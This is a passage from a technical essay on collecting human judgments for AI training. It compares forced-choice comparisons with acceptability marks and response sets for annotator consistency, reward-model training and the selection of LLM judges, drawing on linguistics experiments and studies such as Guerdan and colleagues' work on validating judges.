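Screening annotators for consistency in advance would be difficult, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. A developer who wants to know which annotators are consistent has to repeat some items. But consistency doesn't prove that annotators understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give very stable answers to a question the developer didn't mean to ask.

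### Disagreeing with oneself and with others

Repeating items also shows how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from people who waver. Suppose annotator $a$ picks response A over response B with probability $p_a$ each time she is asked. She gives the same answer twice with probability $p_a^2 + (1-p_a)^2$. If we average this over all annotators and subtract the chance that two different annotators agree, we get

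$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_a)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_a)$ is the variance of the probabilities across annotators. If everyone picks A 73% of the time, the variance is zero and both kinds of agreement are 61%. If 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, agreement between people is still 61%, but everyone agrees with herself every time.

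The variance can't be negative, so on the same items people should agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other. The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which suggests they would have repeated at least that share of their own choices, more than the 68.0% repeated in the memory study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the contractors followed shared instructions and judged different responses. In the memory study, nobody else judged a participant's pairs, so there is no rate of agreement between people to subtract from the 68.0%.

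The formula also works for acceptability marks, with $p_a$ as the probability that an annotator accepts a response, but differences in strictness then add to the variance. If half the annotators accept a response 90% of the time and half accept it 40% of the time, they repeat their own marks 67% of the time on average, but two randomly chosen annotators agree only 55% of the time. Differences in strictness don't affect comparisons, so acceptability marks can look noisier than comparisons just because annotators have different thresholds.

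### The same sentences in several formats

Linguists have long asked people to judge sentences, often to find out whether one version is better than another. Their experiments are useful here because linguists have tried the obvious judgment formats on the same sentences. However, these sentences are much shorter than most model responses, and people judge their grammar rather than their helpfulness.

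*SNAP Judgments* (Mahowald, Graff and colleagues, 2016) tested 100 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* with both forced choice and acceptability ratings. The effects ranged from very large to small or non-existent, so a format for collecting linguistic judgments also has to handle near-ties.

*Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments* (Sprouse and Almeida, 2017) compared forced choice with a rating scale, a yes/no question and magnitude estimation, in which people give each sentence any number they like relative to a reference sentence. It used 50 real contrasts and samples of 5 to 100 people to estimate each format's statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the high power that such work had found for forced choice,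 and also measured whether the results repeat.

Langsford and colleagues used 300 sentences in 150 pairs, each with one sentence that linguists had called acceptable and one they hadn't. Some participants rated sentences on a five-point scale and chose between sentences paired at random. Others used magnitude estimation and chose within the original, targeted pairs. After a few minutes of spot-the-difference puzzles, 270 people judged the same items again in a new order. Another 264 people did the tasks once, to show how the results changed with a new group.

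The table shows the results when the researchers used each format to decide which sentence was better in each of the 150 targeted pairs. A verdict counts as changed if it was statistically significant in only one of the two rounds.

| Format | Changed verdicts, same people | Changed verdicts, new people | No significant verdict in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 11 | 17 | 24 |
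| Magnitude estimation, adjusted for how each person uses numbers | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Choice within targeted pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Choice within random pairs, counting wins | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Choice within random pairs, fitted scores | 12 | 18 | 31 |

Annotators left the fewest verdicts open when they chose within targeted pairs, and they repeated those verdicts about as consistently as the ones they gave on the scale. Chance could explain the differences between formats in the number of changed verdicts, but not in the number of open verdicts.

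The two rows for random pairs come from the same choices. Counting how often a sentence won gave poor results, because its wins depended on which sentences it was compared with. The fitted scores come from a Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry and accounts for how strong those other sentences were. These scores were nearly as reliable as the ratings. Reward models fitted to pairs should benefit similarly, so the poor results from counting wins aren't a reason to distrust comparisons in general.

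Magnitude estimation scores were noticeably less reliable when new people did the task, but the drop was smaller after the researchers adjusted for how each person used numbers. So part of the apparent disagreement came from how people used the scale, not from how they judged the sentences. Acceptability marks have the same problem when some annotators are stricter than others.

These results look much better than 68%, but they measure something easier. Each verdict pools the answers of about 20 people, whose individual changes of mind largely cancel out. The repeats also came in the same sitting instead of days later, and both choice tasks let people say that two sentences were equally acceptable. The experiment had no yes/no task, so it is more direct evidence for rating scales than for acceptability marks.

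When Langsford and colleagues looked at smaller samples of their participants, choosing within pairs was also the only format that sometimes significantly favoured one sentence in one sample and the other sentence in another. This can happen when the test is sensitive, the true difference is tiny and the sample is small. Suppose 55% of people prefer one sentence and a researcher asks 20 people. She will rarely get a significant result, but about one in ten of the significant results will favour the wrong sentence.

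Seeing two sentences together may also change what people notice. In the full sample, choices within targeted pairs contradicted the linguists' published judgments on 14 of the 150 pairs, compared with at most two in any other format. For example, linguists consider "There are leaves burnt" more acceptable than "There are leaves green", and so did people who didn't see them together. People who saw them side by side favoured the second, perhaps because leaves are usually green. They favoured it again on the repeat, although a new group showed no clear preference. An annotator comparing two model responses could likewise favour the one with a nicer opening line each time.

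Viewing sentences side by side also helps people detect differences. *The effect of three basic task features on the sensitivity of acceptability judgment tasks* (Marty, Chemla and Sprouse, 2020) drew on ten experiments and found this benefit whichever response scale people used. Some of forced choice's sensitivity therefore comes from the layout rather than from having to choose. Annotators marking an acceptability set also see all the responses together, so yes/no judgments of isolated sentences may understate the differences a set can detect. The risk is that annotators may also judge the responses partly against one another.

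### Why near-ties are easy to detect and hard to repeat

Forced choice is also sensitive partly because participants cannot answer that two items are equal. In a tutorial for linguists, Hofmeister (2012) called it the best format for finding an effect because it "coerces participants to find a difference". Having to choose makes individual answers less repeatable when the difference is small.

If each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring response A to response B each time they compare them, a large enough group will show the 60–40 split clearly. But one annotator asked twice will give the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A format can therefore reveal a crowd's slight preference very well even when individual labels repeat only slightly more often than chance.

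With acceptability marks, how often an annotator accepts each response also depends on her threshold. The table uses the threshold model, in which an annotator who accepts exactly one of these two responses has the same 60% chance of accepting A. In the middle column, her threshold is halfway between the responses, so she accepts A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. In the last column, both responses are well above her threshold, so she accepts A about 92% of the time and B about 88% of the time. "Detecting" the difference means having an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

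| | Forced choice | Marks, threshold between A and B | Marks, A and B well above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that her judgment orders the pair | 100% | 51% | 18% |
| Annotators needed to detect the difference | 190 | 380 | 1,100 |
| If she ordered the pair once, chance of the same order next time | 52% | 26% | 10% |
| Chance of the opposite order next time | 48% | 24% | 9% |
| Chance of no order next time | 0% | 49% | 82% |

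Forced choice needs the fewest annotators because every answer orders the pair, but its orderings also reverse most often. When both responses are clearly good, acceptability marks leave most near-ties unordered. The near-ties they do order are just as noisy as under forced choice, because when an annotator accepts just one response, that response is still A only 60% of the time. So the marks make the data more stable mainly by leaving near-ties unordered, and they don't make annotators better at judging them.

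Whether forced choice or marks are more stable depends on the measure. In the last column, forced choice more often keeps a pair's order (52% of the time, against 10% for marks), but marks less often reverse it (9%, against 48% for forced choice). Individual marks repeat about 82% of the time in that column, the same rate expected from someone who accepts 90% of responses at random.

The formats are much closer when the responses clearly differ. Suppose an annotator accepts one response 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Under the same model, the annotator would favour the first response in 99% of forced choices and reverse the choice on about 2% of repeats. Acceptability marks would also reverse an ordered pair about 2% of the time, but they would leave the two responses unordered on 18% of repeats.

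Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are clear differences like this one and half are near-ties between two good responses. Forced choice orders every pair and gets 79% of them right. Acceptability marks order only about half as many pairs but get 92% of those right. If the near-ties are close to the annotators' thresholds instead, the figure for marks falls to 84%, because they then order more of the near-ties, essentially at random. Marks should therefore have the greatest advantage when a model writes many comfortably acceptable responses but some slates still contain a bad one.

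Like marks, pairwise comparisons can remove near-ties, either by including an "about the same" button or by keeping only the "much better" judgments. But people may waver between "slightly better" and "about the same" just as they waver around an acceptance threshold. All these methods also discard small preferences that a developer might recover by pooling many judgments.

These calculations also assume that annotators are equally careful in both formats, and that they judge which responses are acceptable by the same qualities they use to judge which are better. A developer can test both assumptions by giving annotators the same slates in each format, in random order, and repeating both a few weeks later. She can then count, for each format, how many of the pairs that an annotator ordered the first time kept their order, reversed or became unordered. To distinguish a reversal rate of 20%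 from one of 10%, she would need about 200 ordered pairs per format, spread over many annotators so that a few erratic ones don't determine the result.

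## Whether reward models and judges come out better

More repeatable judgments are useful only if they lead to a better model or a better decision. In the closest published test, Guerdan and colleagues chose among nine commercial language models to act as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge they chose for its agreement with people's forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one they chose using response sets. They didn't train any models, so this is not direct evidence about reward models.

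*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the same paper, describes the method in more detail. By August 2025 the draft covered as many tasks as the final version but only eight models, so its figures differ slightly.

### Picking a judge, then testing the choice

The researchers started with people's ratings from earlier studies, which covered eleven tasks. One task was about whether online comments are toxic, three were about how sentences relate (such as whether one follows from another), five were about summaries, and two were about chatbot replies.

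For each task, every judge rated 200 items, each of them ten times with a prompt asking for the one option that best applied and ten times with a prompt asking for all the options that could reasonably apply. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the repeated ratings produced forced-choice percentages and approval shares for each judge on every item, just as ratings from a group of people would.

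The researchers then ranked the judges by how closely they agreed with people. The table shows the main ways to measure this agreement.

| Agreement metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | People's most common answer and the judge's most common answer |
| Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α | The same two answers, with a correction for chance |
| KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence | The percentages giving each answer under forced choice |
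| Mean squared error | The approval shares of each rating |

In this table, only mean squared error uses response sets. If $A_k$ is the approval share of rating $k$, the error on one item is

$$\sum_k \left(A_k^{\text{judge}} - A_k^{\text{people}}\right)^2$$

and the metric is the average of this over all items.

The top judge on each metric was then tested on content filtering and prevalence estimation. In content filtering, a developer uses the judge's ratings to block some of another model's outputs. The developer sets a cutoff $\tau$ and blocks an output if the approval share of the bad rating (such as "toxic") is at least $\tau$. The judge's score is the proportion of outputs for which its ratings lead to the same decision as people's ratings. In prevalence estimation, the judge's ratings are used to estimate the share of outputs that have some property. If 45% of outputs reach the cutoff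 under the judge's ratings and 30% do under people's, the judge's bias is 15 percentage points.

A judge can block the right number of outputs overall and still make many wrong decisions. Suppose it wrongly blocks 20 of 200 outputs and wrongly allows another 20. The errors cancel out, so its bias is zero, but a fifth of its decisions are wrong.

For each metric, the researchers measured how much worse the chosen judge did than the best judge available for that job. An example adapted from the draft shows how forced-choice agreement can pick the wrong one:

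| | Yes under forced choice | Approval share of Yes | Decision at a 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | Block |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 40% | Allow |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 50% | Block |

Ten per cent of people accept both Yes and No, and they answer No when they have to choose. Judge 2 has the same response sets as people but answers Yes in those cases. Judge 1 matches people's forced choices perfectly, so KL divergence ranks it first, but it makes the wrong decision.

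### Where the human response sets came from

Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets only from the judges. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers converted these into approval shares by assuming a value for $\beta$, the probability that a rater who picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one. They tried values across the range they had measured in the judges, using the same value for every item in a task.

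Using one value of $\beta$ for every item is a strong assumption. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and every rater says that a comment isn't toxic, the assumption implies that 30% of them would also accept "toxic", whether the comment is an ambiguous joke or a cake recipe.

It also limits what the experiments can show. People's approval share reaches the cutoff when $O_{\text{Yes}} + \beta(1 - O_{\text{Yes}}) \ge \tau$, where $O_{\text{Yes}}$ is the share who picked Yes. Rearranging gives

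$$O_{\text{Yes}} \ge \frac{\tau - \beta}{1 - \beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$ and a cutoff of 50%, people count as wanting to block a comment once 29% of them have picked "toxic". If $\beta$ were 0.5, every comment would meet the cutoff for blocking, including those that nobody called toxic.

The assumed response sets only lower the cutoff applied to the forced choices and never change the order of the items. The experiments can therefore show what goes wrong when people and judges settle on a single answer in different ways, but not whether real response sets would reveal which items people are torn about. Finding those items is a large part of the reason for collecting response sets.

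The comparison also favours the response-set metric by design, because the correct decisions depend on people's approval shares and mean squared error uses those same shares, calculated with the same $\beta$. The comparison is a fair way to show that forced-choice agreement measures the wrong thing for these jobs, but a real developer wouldn't know $\beta$ in advance.

The researchers therefore also tried estimating $\beta$ from a small sample of raters who give both a forced choice and a response set. When they then selected judges by mean squared error, the judges were almost as good. The sample is 100 paired ratings in the main text but 200 in an appendix. The researchers had to simulate these pairs too, since no human response sets existed. A sample of 100 is reasonable if $\beta$ is the same for every item. If 70 of the 100 raters picked No and $\beta$ is 0.3, the estimate has a standard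 error of about 0.055. That figure doesn't include any error from assuming the same $\beta$ for different kinds of items, such as jokes and recipes.

### How forced-choice agreement went wrong

The judges varied widely in $\beta$, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. Suppose two judges at these extremes both label a summary fluent 40% of the time under forced choice. Their approval shares for "fluent" are 46% and 72%, which fall on opposite sides of a 50% cutoff.

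Selecting judges by hit rate, or by metrics that correct it for chance, led to poor choices even when people's $\beta$ was small. Selecting by KL divergence worked nearly as well as selecting by the response-set metric until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A developer whose raters rarely see two reasonable answers would therefore lose little by using KL divergence to compare forced-choice percentages.

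It is less clear which divergence to use. KL divergence depends on whether people or the judge come first in the formula. The draft's main text recommends putting people first, but a caption in its appendix reports that this version did poorly and the reverse did well. The documentation for Guerdan and colleagues' code recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in either order. It also gives an example in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came only fourth under forced choice.

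The largest loss that the draft describes in detail is on the fluency task. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on one version of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The draft gives this as 28%, so the 31% in the final version, which is the worst result and not the average, may also be a difference in percentage points. On one of the sentence tasks, Cohen's κ and the bias measure agreed on the best judge.

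The fluency result doesn't depend on guesses about people, because it assumes that $\beta$ is zero for them. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the judges, whose answers differed between the two prompts. They had used the forced-choice prompt to compare the judges with people, then scored the judges on their response sets. A developer could avoid at least part of this loss by testing a judge with the prompt it will be given in deployment.

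All the metrics used the same items, judges and human forced choices, so differences in data don't explain the results. But small gaps between judges may be noise. With 200 items, a judge that makes the right decision 80% of the time has a standard error of almost three percentage points. Three of the tasks also had only three human ratings per item. If 40% of all raters would say Yes to an item, a majority of three will say Yes about 35% of the time. A loss of three or four points could therefore be noise, but a loss of 28 points is too large to dismiss this way.

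### One rating in place of three

The draft also includes simulations with invented response sets, so the researchers knew everyone's sets. The simulations used 100 items and 50 judges, each a randomly altered copy of the human raters. Forced-choice metrics worked well for choosing judges when people and judges leaned the same way on items with several reasonable ratings, for example by usually saying "toxic", but metrics such as hit rate worked badly when they leaned in opposite directions. In one simulation, four judges tied for first place on these metrics, although one of them was better at the job.

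The simulations also covered fully specified tasks, such as a Yes/No question with a Maybe option. On these tasks, one rating per item was enough to choose judges as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on underspecified tasks. Raters still gave a single answer, so the reduction in ratings came from adding the missing option, not from letting people select several.

The finding that one rating matched three may also be of little practical use. Elsewhere in the draft, Guerdan and colleagues warn that one to three ratings per item lead to poor choices of judge, whichever metric a developer uses.

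In the simulations, careless raters made the ranking of judges only slightly less accurate, at least under mean squared error. According to the code's documentation, this means that even quick, noisy response sets are good enough for choosing a judge. I am wary of that conclusion because the simulated judges differed from people at random, in ways unrelated to the raters' mistakes.

Real judges may make the same mistakes as human raters. If hurried raters miss an insult in dialect, a judge that also misses it will look better than one that catches it when both are scored against the raters' labels.

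### Why this doesn't settle the question for training

A content filter is used to decide whether a response exceeds some threshold, while a reward model is mainly used to decide which of two responses is better. When a whole task has one $\beta$, forced-choice percentages and approval shares put items in the same order, so a reward model could learn that order from either. The judge experiments therefore support using response sets for yes-or-no decisions, such as blocking toxic output, but are not evidence that the sets would improve rankings. The two orders could differ if people's tolerance varied between items. It probably does, but the experiments assumed it didn't.

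Judges and reward models are indirectly connected, because developers also use LLM judges to label training data. A badly chosen judge would pass its bias on to the reward model, though nobody measured that effect here.

### What training comparisons have found

Several papers compare ways of training on more than the winner of each pair, but none discussed here uses acceptability sets marked by people. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests whether a reward model improves when it also learns how strong each preference is. It uses the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts. Each comparison has four annotations, which record whether the preference was clear or slight.

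Using these stated strengths raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.414$). If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +2.0 points, so the method might help noticeably or do slight harm. *ResponseRank* suggests two reasons for the small gain. The method can learn only from comparisons with different strength labels, and the dataset's imbalance limited how many of these were available. People's reports of how strongly they prefer a response are also noisy. Both models learned from the same dataset, but the strength labels took annotators extra effort.

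An older comparison, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), comes closer to testing two kinds of judgment. It added preferences to a dataset whose responses already had helpfulness ratings, then trained Bradley–Terry models on the preferences and regression models to predict the ratings. The best models of each kind scored almost the same on RewardBench, and a model that combined the two approaches did best. These results are mildly encouraging for acceptability marks, which also judge each response on its own, and for asking annotators to star a favourite as well. But a five-point rating averaged over several people contains much more information than one person's yes or no.

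KTO learns from yes-or-no labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that it matched or beat preference-based methods for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the comparisons with DPO, they made the labels from existing preference pairs, so the annotators and responses were the same and only the loss changed. Those comparisons therefore don't show whether it is better to collect yes-or-no judgments or pairwise ones.

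Research on ties is relevant when an annotator accepts both responses in a pair. Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse, but did not hurt their two versions of DPO that model ties. Adding ties also kept the trained model closer to its starting point. A developer who randomly picks a winner from two accepted responses should therefore expect some harm to performance. The experiments don't show that two acceptance marks work as well as an explicit tie.

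Tang and Feng report that RCPO outperformed pairwise methods on two common tests of chat models. Its versions that learn from a single best response or a ranked top few use more than two responses per prompt, so some of the gain may come from the extra information.

The tweet study by Kern and colleagues is slight evidence against checklists, because the model trained on labels from the one-screen checklist was the worst at recognising offensive language.

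### Reward models and equally good answers

Acceptability sets should be most useful when a request has many good answers, and there is some evidence that reward models do worse on such requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests from real users. Twenty-five people judged each example. Reward models and LLM judges matched people's ratings less well when the responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

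Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the correlation between a reward model's score and a response's true quality falls when responses are more alike, even if the model's errors are no larger. Suppose the score is true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.89 if quality has a standard deviation of 2, but 0.45 if quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. The study also didn't train reward models on different kinds of judgment, so it didn't test whether acceptability sets, which might fix the weakness it found, actually do.

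### The missing comparison

A limited search of work from 2026 found no experiment that collected both acceptability sets and forced-choice comparisons from people and then trained language models on each. One may exist, but for now the evidence for better reward models is indirect.

A fair experiment would give both formats the same amount of annotator time. At the speeds assumed earlier, an annotator can complete 34 comparisons in an hour, each from a different prompt, or 16 slates of four responses. If annotators accept two responses per slate, those slates yield 64 ordered pairs but cover fewer than half as many prompts. Matching the number of pairs instead would favour forced choice, which would get more annotator time and more varied prompts. The experiment would also need to assign annotators to the formats at random, so that one format didn't end up with the more careful people.

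The choice of test can also affect which format does better. Training on forced choices could have an advantage when the test asks which response is better, and training on acceptability sets could have one when the test counts acceptable responses, because in each case the test matches the question the annotators answered. Researchers comparing the formats should report both tests, using judgments from people who supplied none of the training data.

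They would also need several training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between formats would have a standard error of about 0.44 points with five runs per format. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.2 points. Repeated runs on the same labels don't show how much the result depends on who did the labelling, so the researchers should also split the annotators into groups and train separate models on each group's judgments.
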